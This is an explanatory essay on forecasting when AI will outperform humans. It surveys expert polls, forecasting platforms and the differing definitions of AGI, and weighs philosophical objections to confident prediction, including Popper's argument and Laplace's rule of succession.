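# Predicting whether AI will outperform humans, and whether that outcome is wanted

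## Two questions about the future of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people need intelligence, such as translating a contract, writing a program or proving a theorem. One question about its future is whether AI will outperform humans at most or all such work, and by when. People arguing about AI often mix this question with whether that outcome would be good, which is a question about values that a prediction does not answer.

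A translator might give AI a 90% chance of outperforming humans within her lifetime and hope, for the sake of her trade, that it never does. Her brother, who has an illness no doctor can treat, might badly want a machine that outdoes every medical researcher alive, but put the chance that anyone will build one at 10%. If new evidence lowered the translator's estimate to 10%, she would be relieved, but her wishes would not change.

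Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the methods behind current AI, is a real example of someone close to the translator's position. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC in September 2026 that machines "may soon be smarter than us" and that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable.

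Anyone making a decision should distinguish between the two questions. A *forecast* here is a statement of how probable an event is, usually by a given date. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes by how much someone wants them, whatever their probability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that two people who accept the same forecast, such as a government official and a venture capitalist, may still decide differently because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the researchers then checked and revised.)

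### What a forecast means

A 30% chance of rain tomorrow is easy to understand because we can count how often it rained on similar days. AI can outperform humans for the first time only once, if it ever does, so there are no similar cases to count, and it is reasonable to ask what a probability means here. Hinton said of his 10% figure that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

People usually take a probability to measure how confident the forecaster is, and a bet makes this precise. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance should think 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. She should be willing to buy the ticket at 25 cents or sell it at 35. For AI, the ticket is mostly a thought experiment, since it might pay out in 2060, when its holder may be dead or money may matter less. But it shows how a forecast differs from a remark such as "it could happen",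 which doesn't commit the speaker to any price.

A single event cannot prove a 30% forecast wrong, because things with a 30% chance do happen, but a forecaster's record can be checked over many forecasts. If her *calibration* is good, about three in ten of the events to which she gave 30% happened. Forecasting tournaments also score each answer separately, often by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes that the chance is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². That sum is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster who wants a good score has no reason to exaggerate in either direction.

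People who do consistently well in these tournaments are called *superforecasters*. Most of their record comes from short-range political and economic questions, which resolve soon enough to be scored. Nobody has yet been scored on predicting the arrival of human-level AI, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The probability of an event needs a deadline. A forecaster can estimate, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then, and these probabilities form a *distribution over dates*. They can only rise or stay level from one year to the next, and they need not reach 100%, because the event may never happen. Here are two invented forecasters, A and B.

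| Probability that the event has happened by | 2030 | 2035 | 2042 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Forecaster B | 0% | 2% | 50% | 97% | 99% |

A and B have the same *median date*, 2042, the year by which each gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Saying that both "predict AI in 2042" would misdescribe their forecasts. A assigns 20 percentage points to the seven years after 2035, or just under 3 points a year, and so considers 2042 itself an unlikely year for the event. A gives the event a 30% chance of happening by 2035, while B gives it 2%, a difference that matters to an official deciding whether to be ready by then.

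The chance that the event never happens also affects the median. If A is asked for a date on the assumption that the event happens before 2100, the median becomes the date by which A's original forecast reaches 40%, half of the 80% chance A gives the event by 2100. That date is about 2038 or 2039, three or four years earlier than A's original median, though A's beliefs haven't changed. A forecaster who gives the event less than a 50% chance of ever happening has no median date unless the question includes such an assumption.

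### Who makes these forecasts

AI researchers know how current systems work and which problems have resisted years of effort, but most have little practice in putting probabilities on the future. They also differ in what they know about the present, since staff at the leading companies use new systems before the public does. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would improve itself at an explosive rate. This may be because the company researchers had seen something the academics had not, or because people who already expect explosive progress are more likely to join such companies, and 25 interviews are not enough to tell which.

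Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting in general. They tend to ask how often similar things have happened before, then adjust as news comes in. This works well for elections, but is less certain to work for something without precedent. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites 33 superforecasters who in 2022 gave a median 25% chance of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) by 2048. AGI is roughly AI at or above human level across a wide range of work. They answered before the release of ChatGPT, which led many people to expect AGI sooner.

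On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability and revise it at any time, and the site combines the answers. Each question has a *resolution criterion*, a test fixed in advance that decides whether the event has happened. The combined forecast can change within days of a new result, but it reflects only what the participants know. 80,000 Hours suspects that the participants on Metaculus are unusually interested in AI.

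Modellers start from something measurable, extend its trend, and estimate how far the trend must run before the event occurs. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead described in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* how their forecasts had changed over three months. Their milestone was an AI so good at programming that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the reason was new data on the length of programming task, measured in skilled-human working time, that AI systems can complete. He now thought this length was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He also reduced the task length he thought AI would need to manage at an 80% success rate from three years to one, because a recent system had impressed him. An advantage of this method is that readers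 can distinguish the new doubling time, which rests largely on measurement, from the shorter task requirement, which rests largely on judgment.

Company leaders know their unreleased systems, budgets and plans, but they also need investors and customers. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s view that some of the grandest claims may have "at least one eye on marketing". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has acknowledged a different motive. He meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

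On the other side, Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, as International Business Times Australia reported. In any case, a motive is only a reason to check a claim, and Todd (2026) checked some in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that over 18 months, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, AI experts predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters predicted even slower progress than the experts. This favours the leaders, though 18 months is a short test for people who predict events years or decades away.

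### Fifty years of asking experts

The earliest known poll dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system as intelligent as an adult human. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie gave almost no details of the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the results under the heading "percentage", but the figures add up to 62 and look like numbers of people: one answered 10 years, 17 answered 20, 19 answered 50 and 25 answered more than 50.

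The median answer was therefore fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observes that this group does not fit early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism, since respondents in almost all later surveys put human-level AI fewer years away. She cautions that there seem to have been only five possible answers, so someone who thought 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The same scientists also judged the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, which about half of those who replied called negligible and most of the others called substantial.

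Grace knew of no other survey on human-level AI from the next three decades. In 2006, fifty years after a meeting at Dartmouth College launched the field, the organisers of a conference there asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen, according to results that Müller and Bostrom obtained and published.

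In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked for the years by which the chance of achieving it would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, whereas Michie's respondents had given only one date. The medians for the three probabilities were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

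Only 170 people replied, and 72 of them came from the AGI conferences, where 65% of those invited responded. Their median for the 50% date was 2040. Among the most-cited authors, 29% replied, with a median of 2050. The overall median of 2040 therefore depends heavily on people who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI. Respondents could also answer "never", which seven did for the 50% date and 28 did for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians, which makes them earlier than they should be, especially the median of 2075 for the 90% date.

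Respondents also answered a separate question about the long-run effect on humanity if such machines came to exist. On average they gave a 52% chance to a good or extremely good effect and 31% to a bad or extremely bad one. The AGI group, with the earliest median date, gave 24% to the worst option, existential catastrophe, while the most-cited authors gave it 8%. Evidently people could expect these machines early, and even favour research towards them, without feeling safe about the result. The question covered only consequences, and nobody asked the respondents whether they wanted anyone to build the machines.

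Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has put such questions to far more people, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. The first round received 352 responses, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), and the latest had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts kept the name "high-level machine intelligence" but applied it to a much harder test, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date moved from 2061 in the first round to 2042 in answers from December 2024, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, says that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

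*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results of LEAP, a three-year project that began in 2025. Its organisers regularly survey the same panel of computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public to compare the groups and see whether individuals change their minds. Across all questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from uncertainty within each expert's own answers.

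After half a century of predictions, forecasters still disagree about when AGI will arrive. In October 2026 Hassabis said that he expected it within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029; in December 2025 he had given a range of five to ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the median LEAP expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2065, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and a median date in the later 2050s, if one treats the panel's median answers as the views of a single person.

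So serious forecasts from the same year differ by two to three decades, partly because their definitions differ. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) explains that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The LEAP panel considered a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost. But Sarma and colleagues find that much of the disagreement remains under a fixed definition, and that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

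## What would count as AI outperforming humans

Anyone forecasting when AI will outperform humans first has to define what would count as outperforming them. Suppose that by 2035 AI reads medical scans more accurately than any radiologist, at a tenth of the cost, but hospitals still employ radiologists to talk to patients, argue with surgeons and take responsibility for mistakes. Two people could agree on all these facts and still reasonably disagree about whether AI had outperformed radiologists.

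### The definitions in use

AI Impacts asks researchers about two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore advantages that only a human can have, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption," so both milestones could be reached while everyone still has a job.

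Even specialists confuse AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with Müller and Bostrom's, which is easier to meet. When Sarma and colleagues compare HLMI with full automation of labor (FAOL) in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they give Müller and Bostrom's definition, although respondents' dates were for AI Impacts' harder one.

The LEAP panel forecasts AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defines as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The human standard is performance in 2025, so professionals who get better with AI's help don't make it harder to meet. The panelists forecast when more than half of their own panel will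 agree that such a system exists. A footnote to the same results instead describes the event as a commercial system beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

Two Metaculus questions each rely on a list of tests. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. It must also work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the "first general AI system", the Turing test lasts two hours and the judges can use images and sound. That system must also score highly on questions from dozens of academic subjects, solve programming problems, and control a robot to assemble a model car.

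The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the term *automated coder* for the programming milestone in Kokotajlo's April forecast. AI reaches this milestone when the leading company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. The company might still do best with both, so it could meet this test while employing all its engineers.

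A later milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Company leaders usually give shorter definitions, such as Hassabis's "full range" of human abilities. Shane Legg, his DeepMind co-founder, also uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of thinking we typically expect of people.

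### Where the definitions differ

A system that can do every task except one does not qualify as HLMI. It could still pass LEAP's test, which leaves out up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. For a lawyer, that tenth might include deciding whether to settle a case, and her firm would still need her to make that decision.

Definitions also differ in which humans AI has to beat. Legg means what people can typically do. LEAP's main definition uses a professional better than nine in ten others, and its footnote uses the best. AI Impacts specifies only "human workers". For a skill like mathematics, where the best people are far better than the typical person, AI might meet these standards years apart.

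HLMI and FAOL include physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing, but LEAP's definition of AGI does not, and the automated coder does no physical work. Metaculus's harder question includes one physical task, assembling a model car, so a forecaster who is optimistic about software and pessimistic about robots should give it a later date than they would if it included only the other tests.

Cost matters because a machine might do a job well but be too expensive to be worth using. If a human translator costs $40 an hour, a system of the same quality at $150 an hour could meet LEAP's cost limit, which would be $200, but it would fail AI Impacts' requirement that machines be cheaper than humans. Metaculus's tests have no cost limit.

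The definitions also differ on how much has to happen outside the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: capability, when a system can do the work; deployment, when employers and others use it widely; and the transformation of society, when that use changes how people live. HLMI and FAOL belong to the first stage. LEAP's AGI goes slightly further by requiring that the system be available to buy, though not that anyone buys it.

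In response to a separate LEAP question about the third stage, experts gave an average 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would at least match that of a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Their median answers on AGI imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (an 80% chance that it comes before 2100, times a 25% chance that, if so, it comes by 2039). Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but many of these experts seem to think AI could transform society on that scale without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

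### Current median dates

The table gives the latest median date for each definition, or the closest equivalent. Hassabis gave a range of years without a probability, and the news site Cybernews surveyed researchers on how many years away AGI was.

| Forecaster | Event | When asked | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
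| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI: the kinds of thinking people can typically do | December 2025 | 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI: four tests | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Researchers in the Cybernews survey | AGI: a wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained human | October 2026 | Three to five years away |
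| Metaculus | "First general AI system": harder tests, including a robot | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts respondents | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI: 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
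| AI Impacts respondents | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2098 |

Most of the early dates are for narrower or easier events, but differences in definition don't explain the whole order. HLMI looks harder than LEAP's AGI because it includes physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. But AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI an earlier median date than LEAP's experts gave AGI, and they answered more than a year before LEAP's experts, when AI was less capable. The two surveys asked different people, and that may matter more here than the definitions.

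The forecast with the earliest date in the table is also one of the most recent. In August 2026 Kokotajlo still gave the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November he and his colleagues all said it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. An AI that can replace the world's best AI researchers can presumably also program, so this forecast implies that the automated coder will probably arrive by then too. Kokotajlo's April forecast for the automated coder is therefore outdated.

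METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report as proprietary, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

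In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. If nobody slowed progress, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also complained that people discussing timelines were treating different events as if they were the same.

Other warnings that autumn concerned different events. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. *Mother Jones* calls a government falling so soon an outlier even among the predictions of people who fear AI most. Christiano's warning doesn't give a date for AGI, since a system could cause a disaster without being able to do a lawyer's job. The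 table also leaves out the "AGI 2027" of the *State of AI Report*, an annual industry review, because it comes without a definition of AGI, so there is no specific event to list beside the date.

### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey that produced both the HLMI and FAOL dates. Portfolio reports these as a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098. An occupation seems to consist of tasks. A baker, for example, orders flour, mixes dough, watches the oven and deals with customers, and a machine that did each of these better and more cheaply would do the baker's job better and more cheaply.

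If so, FAOL has to arrive no later than HLMI, but the survey's forecast for FAOL is 56 years later than its forecast for HLMI. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 would mean at least a 50% chance of FAOL by then. FAOL could come earlier than HLMI, because some tasks belong to no occupation and because FAOL requires only that someone could build the machines.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates also appears in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it is not an accident of one sample. In 2016, the median date for HLMI was 45 years away. For FAOL, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL in the 2022 survey, and 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

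The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) almost halved, from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. However, respondents in all three rounds placed FAOL about four times as far in the future as HLMI (3.7, 3.9 and 4.1 times). The ratio was similar for earlier, less likely dates. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, 4 years away, and of FAOL by 2037, 14 years away. Researchers came to expect both events sooner, but whatever makes them expect the automation of occupations so much later than that of tasks did not weaken.

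Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, note that the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) asked respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, while the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) did not. Someone who expects a war or a ban on AI research should therefore give a later date for FAOL than for HLMI.

We can estimate how likely disruption would have to be to explain the gap. Suppose a respondent gives both events a 90% chance of happening by 2098 if there is no disruption. To bring FAOL down to 50%, she would need to see a 44% chance that some disruption prevents it until then, since 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5. If she started from 80%, she would need 37.5%. Respondents in the 2024 survey gave a median 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Wars, bans and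 economic collapse would add to that, but we doubt they add enough to explain most of the gap.

The questions also came in different contexts, because the survey asked about FAOL after asking when AI would be able to do several particular occupations. Someone who has just imagined a machine dealing with a frightened patient or an angry customer may have more obstacles in mind than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. If the two definitions describe the same event, any resulting difference in answers would be a *framing effect*, a change caused by wording a question differently without changing its meaning.

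Respondents may not have understood AI outperforming humans at every task and at every occupation as the same event. "Task" suggests something short, such as summarising a report, whereas an occupation requires people to choose what to do next, remember what happened last month and fix their own mistakes.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged how well AI models performed on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's classification of occupations. In mid-2024 the models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person around an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 on over 70%. If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks by 2030 with a success rate between 88% and 97%.

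Suppose a job involves twelve tasks in a row, any failure ruins the result, and failures are independent. A system that succeeds at each task 97% of the time would finish about 69% of the jobs (0.97 to the twelfth power), and one that succeeds 88% of the time would finish about 22%. A researcher who thinks of tasks as short pieces of work can therefore reasonably expect machines to master tasks long before occupations. Strictly, the HLMI question rules out this reading of "task", because finishing the whole job correctly is also a task.

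Respondents may also think of tasks as computer work but of occupations as including physical jobs such as roofing and surgery. If so, their HLMI date is a forecast for something closer to LEAP's AGI, which excludes physical work. The dates fit this reading fairly well, since 2042 is much closer than 2098 to LEAP's 2050.

The name "full automation of labor" may also mislead people, because it suggests a world in which nobody has a job. Respondents who picture that world might add decades to their forecasts to allow for laws, unions and customers who prefer a human, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. They would then be predicting deployment, although AI Impacts asked about capability.

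According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and questions may contribute. AI Impacts could test this by varying one feature at a time. For example, it could ask some respondents about FAOL without the earlier questions on particular occupations, or add the assumption about disruption to both questions, and see how much the predicted dates change.

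In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz described the 2023 results as full of contradictions. If the definitions are read literally, the respondents do contradict themselves as a group, but this doesn't show that many individuals did, since only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A researcher who noticed the conflict could fix it by forecasting a later date for HLMI, an earlier date for full automation of labor (FAOL), or changing both, and we can't tell from the survey which most of them would choose.

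Anyone quoting the survey should therefore give both dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that coverage of the results had mentioned HLMI far more often than FAOL, so most readers have seen only the earlier date. The reanalysis combined the 2023 answers into a single forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A single forecast makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument, but it no longer refers to a clearly defined event, because it averages answers to two questions that respondents evidently understood differently.

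The wording of the question has a large effect on these forecasts. Between 2016 and 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the date by almost three times as much. Changes in the answers to one question over time are more informative than any single date, because the wording stays nearly the same. The median dates for tasks and for occupations have both moved steadily earlier since 2022.

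### Hard cases

A system could solve nearly every problem on the hardest mathematics benchmarks, as the best models did by late 2026, and still need supervision to get through a week's work. It would be far better than the typical human at mathematics, and might well count as general under a list of examinations like Metaculus's easier question. It wouldn't be HLMI, because it would do some tasks worse than people. It wouldn't satisfy Legg's minimal AGI either if we typically expect people to manage a week's work without supervision, as we surely do.

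Research is a harder case because AI can now do much of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, which plan and carry out work over many steps. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

Twelve of the study's coauthors predicted beforehand how likely the agents were to produce a paper that the original authors would accept. Seven put the chance at 30% or less, and only one put it above 60%. When asked what would cause a failure, seven chose creativity and judgment, and one chose execution. Two case studies are too few to show how good AI is at research, but the outcome fits what most of these coauthors expected.

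Such agents wouldn't meet the definition of a superhuman AI researcher, since no company would prefer them to the world's best human team, but their engineering does count in favour of calling them automated coders. LEAP's test is less clear because it depends on how one counts tasks, and the share of tasks is a poor guide when one task determines whether the others were worth doing. If a researcher's job is a hundred tasks and ninety of them are engineering, an agent that excels at those ninety meets the test for that occupation, even though it can't tell which results are worth publishing. If choosing a question, judging the evidence and revising the argument count as many separate tasks, the same agent fails.

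The required quality of work also differs. Mertens and colleagues' projection for 2030 concerns work of "minimally sufficient quality", whereas LEAP requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile. A person could accept the projection and expect LEAP's AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

In an online survey of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October 2026, 23 (22.3%) said that AGI already exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't trained for, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech. Another 24.3% of the researchers expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. Even if the sample were random, the 22.3% could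 be off by about eight percentage points in either direction.

The respondents who said yes have a reasonable case. Today's models translate, program, explain tax law and prove theorems, often better than a well-trained person and without separate training for each new request, and "a wide range" doesn't mean every task. Someone who says no can argue that a well-trained human can hold down a job, and that a system which needs a person to check its work hasn't reached that level. Both answers fit the definition because it doesn't specify how wide the range must be or how long the system must work alone.

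Some of the disagreement is about facts, though. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% said that current methods are enough. These two groups should expect different things from the next few models, whether or not they call those models AGI. A researcher who says that AGI exists could make her claim testable by naming a job that an employer could hand to current AI for a year without a human checking the work.

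## Arguments against confident prediction, and the replies

About half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey think AGI needs a breakthrough. If they are right, anyone who gives a date for AGI is predicting a discovery, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought that logic rules out such predictions. Other critics of confident forecasts say that AGI has no precedent, that nobody knows what it requires, or that nobody has shown any skill at forecasting so far ahead.

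### We cannot know today what we shall discover tomorrow

Popper's target was what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its course, as Marxists claimed to predict the end of capitalism. The preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) contains a short argument against it, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes apart line by line. The core of it is this:

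1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper argued that we cannot predict the growth of scientific knowledge because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on Popper's book, uses the internet as an example. Someone in 1957 who clearly understood how the internet would work would already have made the discovery, so it would no longer have been a future one. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have known how far later discoveries would raise food production.

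The argument applies more directly to AI than to most of history, because AI research is an attempt to add to knowledge. If human-level AI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, we can't describe the idea, and we have little basis for guessing when someone will have it.

The usual reply is that people can predict an achievement without knowing how it will come about. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out that some people in the early twentieth century foresaw television without understanding how to make a set. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, took a similar view of machine intelligence in 1983. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he was surer that technology would transform humanity than of how it would do so, and he wrote that the process "cannot yet be predicted".

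The Mises Wire article itself prefers the more direct objection that Popper's claim about scientific knowledge is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever we don't know yet, of course we don't know it yet. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That reason would hold even if the students knew every answer. So Popper hasn't proved that any surprises are coming, although the article's writer thinks they probably are.

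Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some of his critics but concludes that Popper's argument rests on a weak form of historicism. That argument seems to assume that knowledge will keep shaping history as it has so far.

The television example is less helpful to forecasters than it looks. We remember that prediction because it came true, and forget predictions of inventions that never appeared. The prediction also gave no date. Predicting a date requires estimating how much remains to be discovered, which Popper thought we couldn't do. The reply therefore supports "AI will outperform humans some day" much better than "AI will outperform humans by 2035".

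According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper did accept conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but human society isn't like that. Popper also distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which can change or reverse when the conditions behind them change.

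Fisher and Severini describe an early case of treating a trend as a law. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction had been doubling regularly and derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

Popper's argument doesn't rule out a conditional forecast such as "if spending on computers keeps growing and current methods are enough, AI will do most office work by 2035", but the forecaster still has to say how likely the conditions are. If current methods are enough, the remaining work needs few new ideas, and Popper's argument is much weaker. If AI needs a breakthrough, the argument is a good reason to distrust any precise date.

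### No precedent, so no base rate

Superforecasters usually start from a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Critics of AI forecasts argue that a justified probability needs a base rate, and that AI outperforming humans has no base rate because there are no similar cases. They conclude that a forecaster who gives a probability is making it up.

One reply uses a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely. This amounts to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a success and one with a failure. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2).

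To get the chance of failure in every one of the next *m* years, we multiply the yearly chances:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of success at some point in those years is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Most people date AI research from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, so by 2026 the field had gone 70 years without success. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of success of 10/81, or 12%, within ten years, and 24/95, or 25%, within 24 years. But one could argue that the early decades hardly count as attempts, because the neural-network methods behind current AI became dominant only around 2012. Counting from that year gives 14 years of failure, which raises the chance of success within ten years to 10/25, or 40%, and moves the median date from 2097 to 2041.

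Both calculations apply Laplace's rule to the same fact, that AI has not yet outperformed humans. They differ only in which years they count as attempts, which is a matter of judgment. Much of the resulting probability therefore comes from the choice of start date, rather than from ignorance alone.

The rule also gives absurd results early on. Before any failures, it puts the chance of success in the first year at 50%. Someone who applied it at the Dartmouth meeting would have given human-level AI a 91% chance of arriving by 1966.

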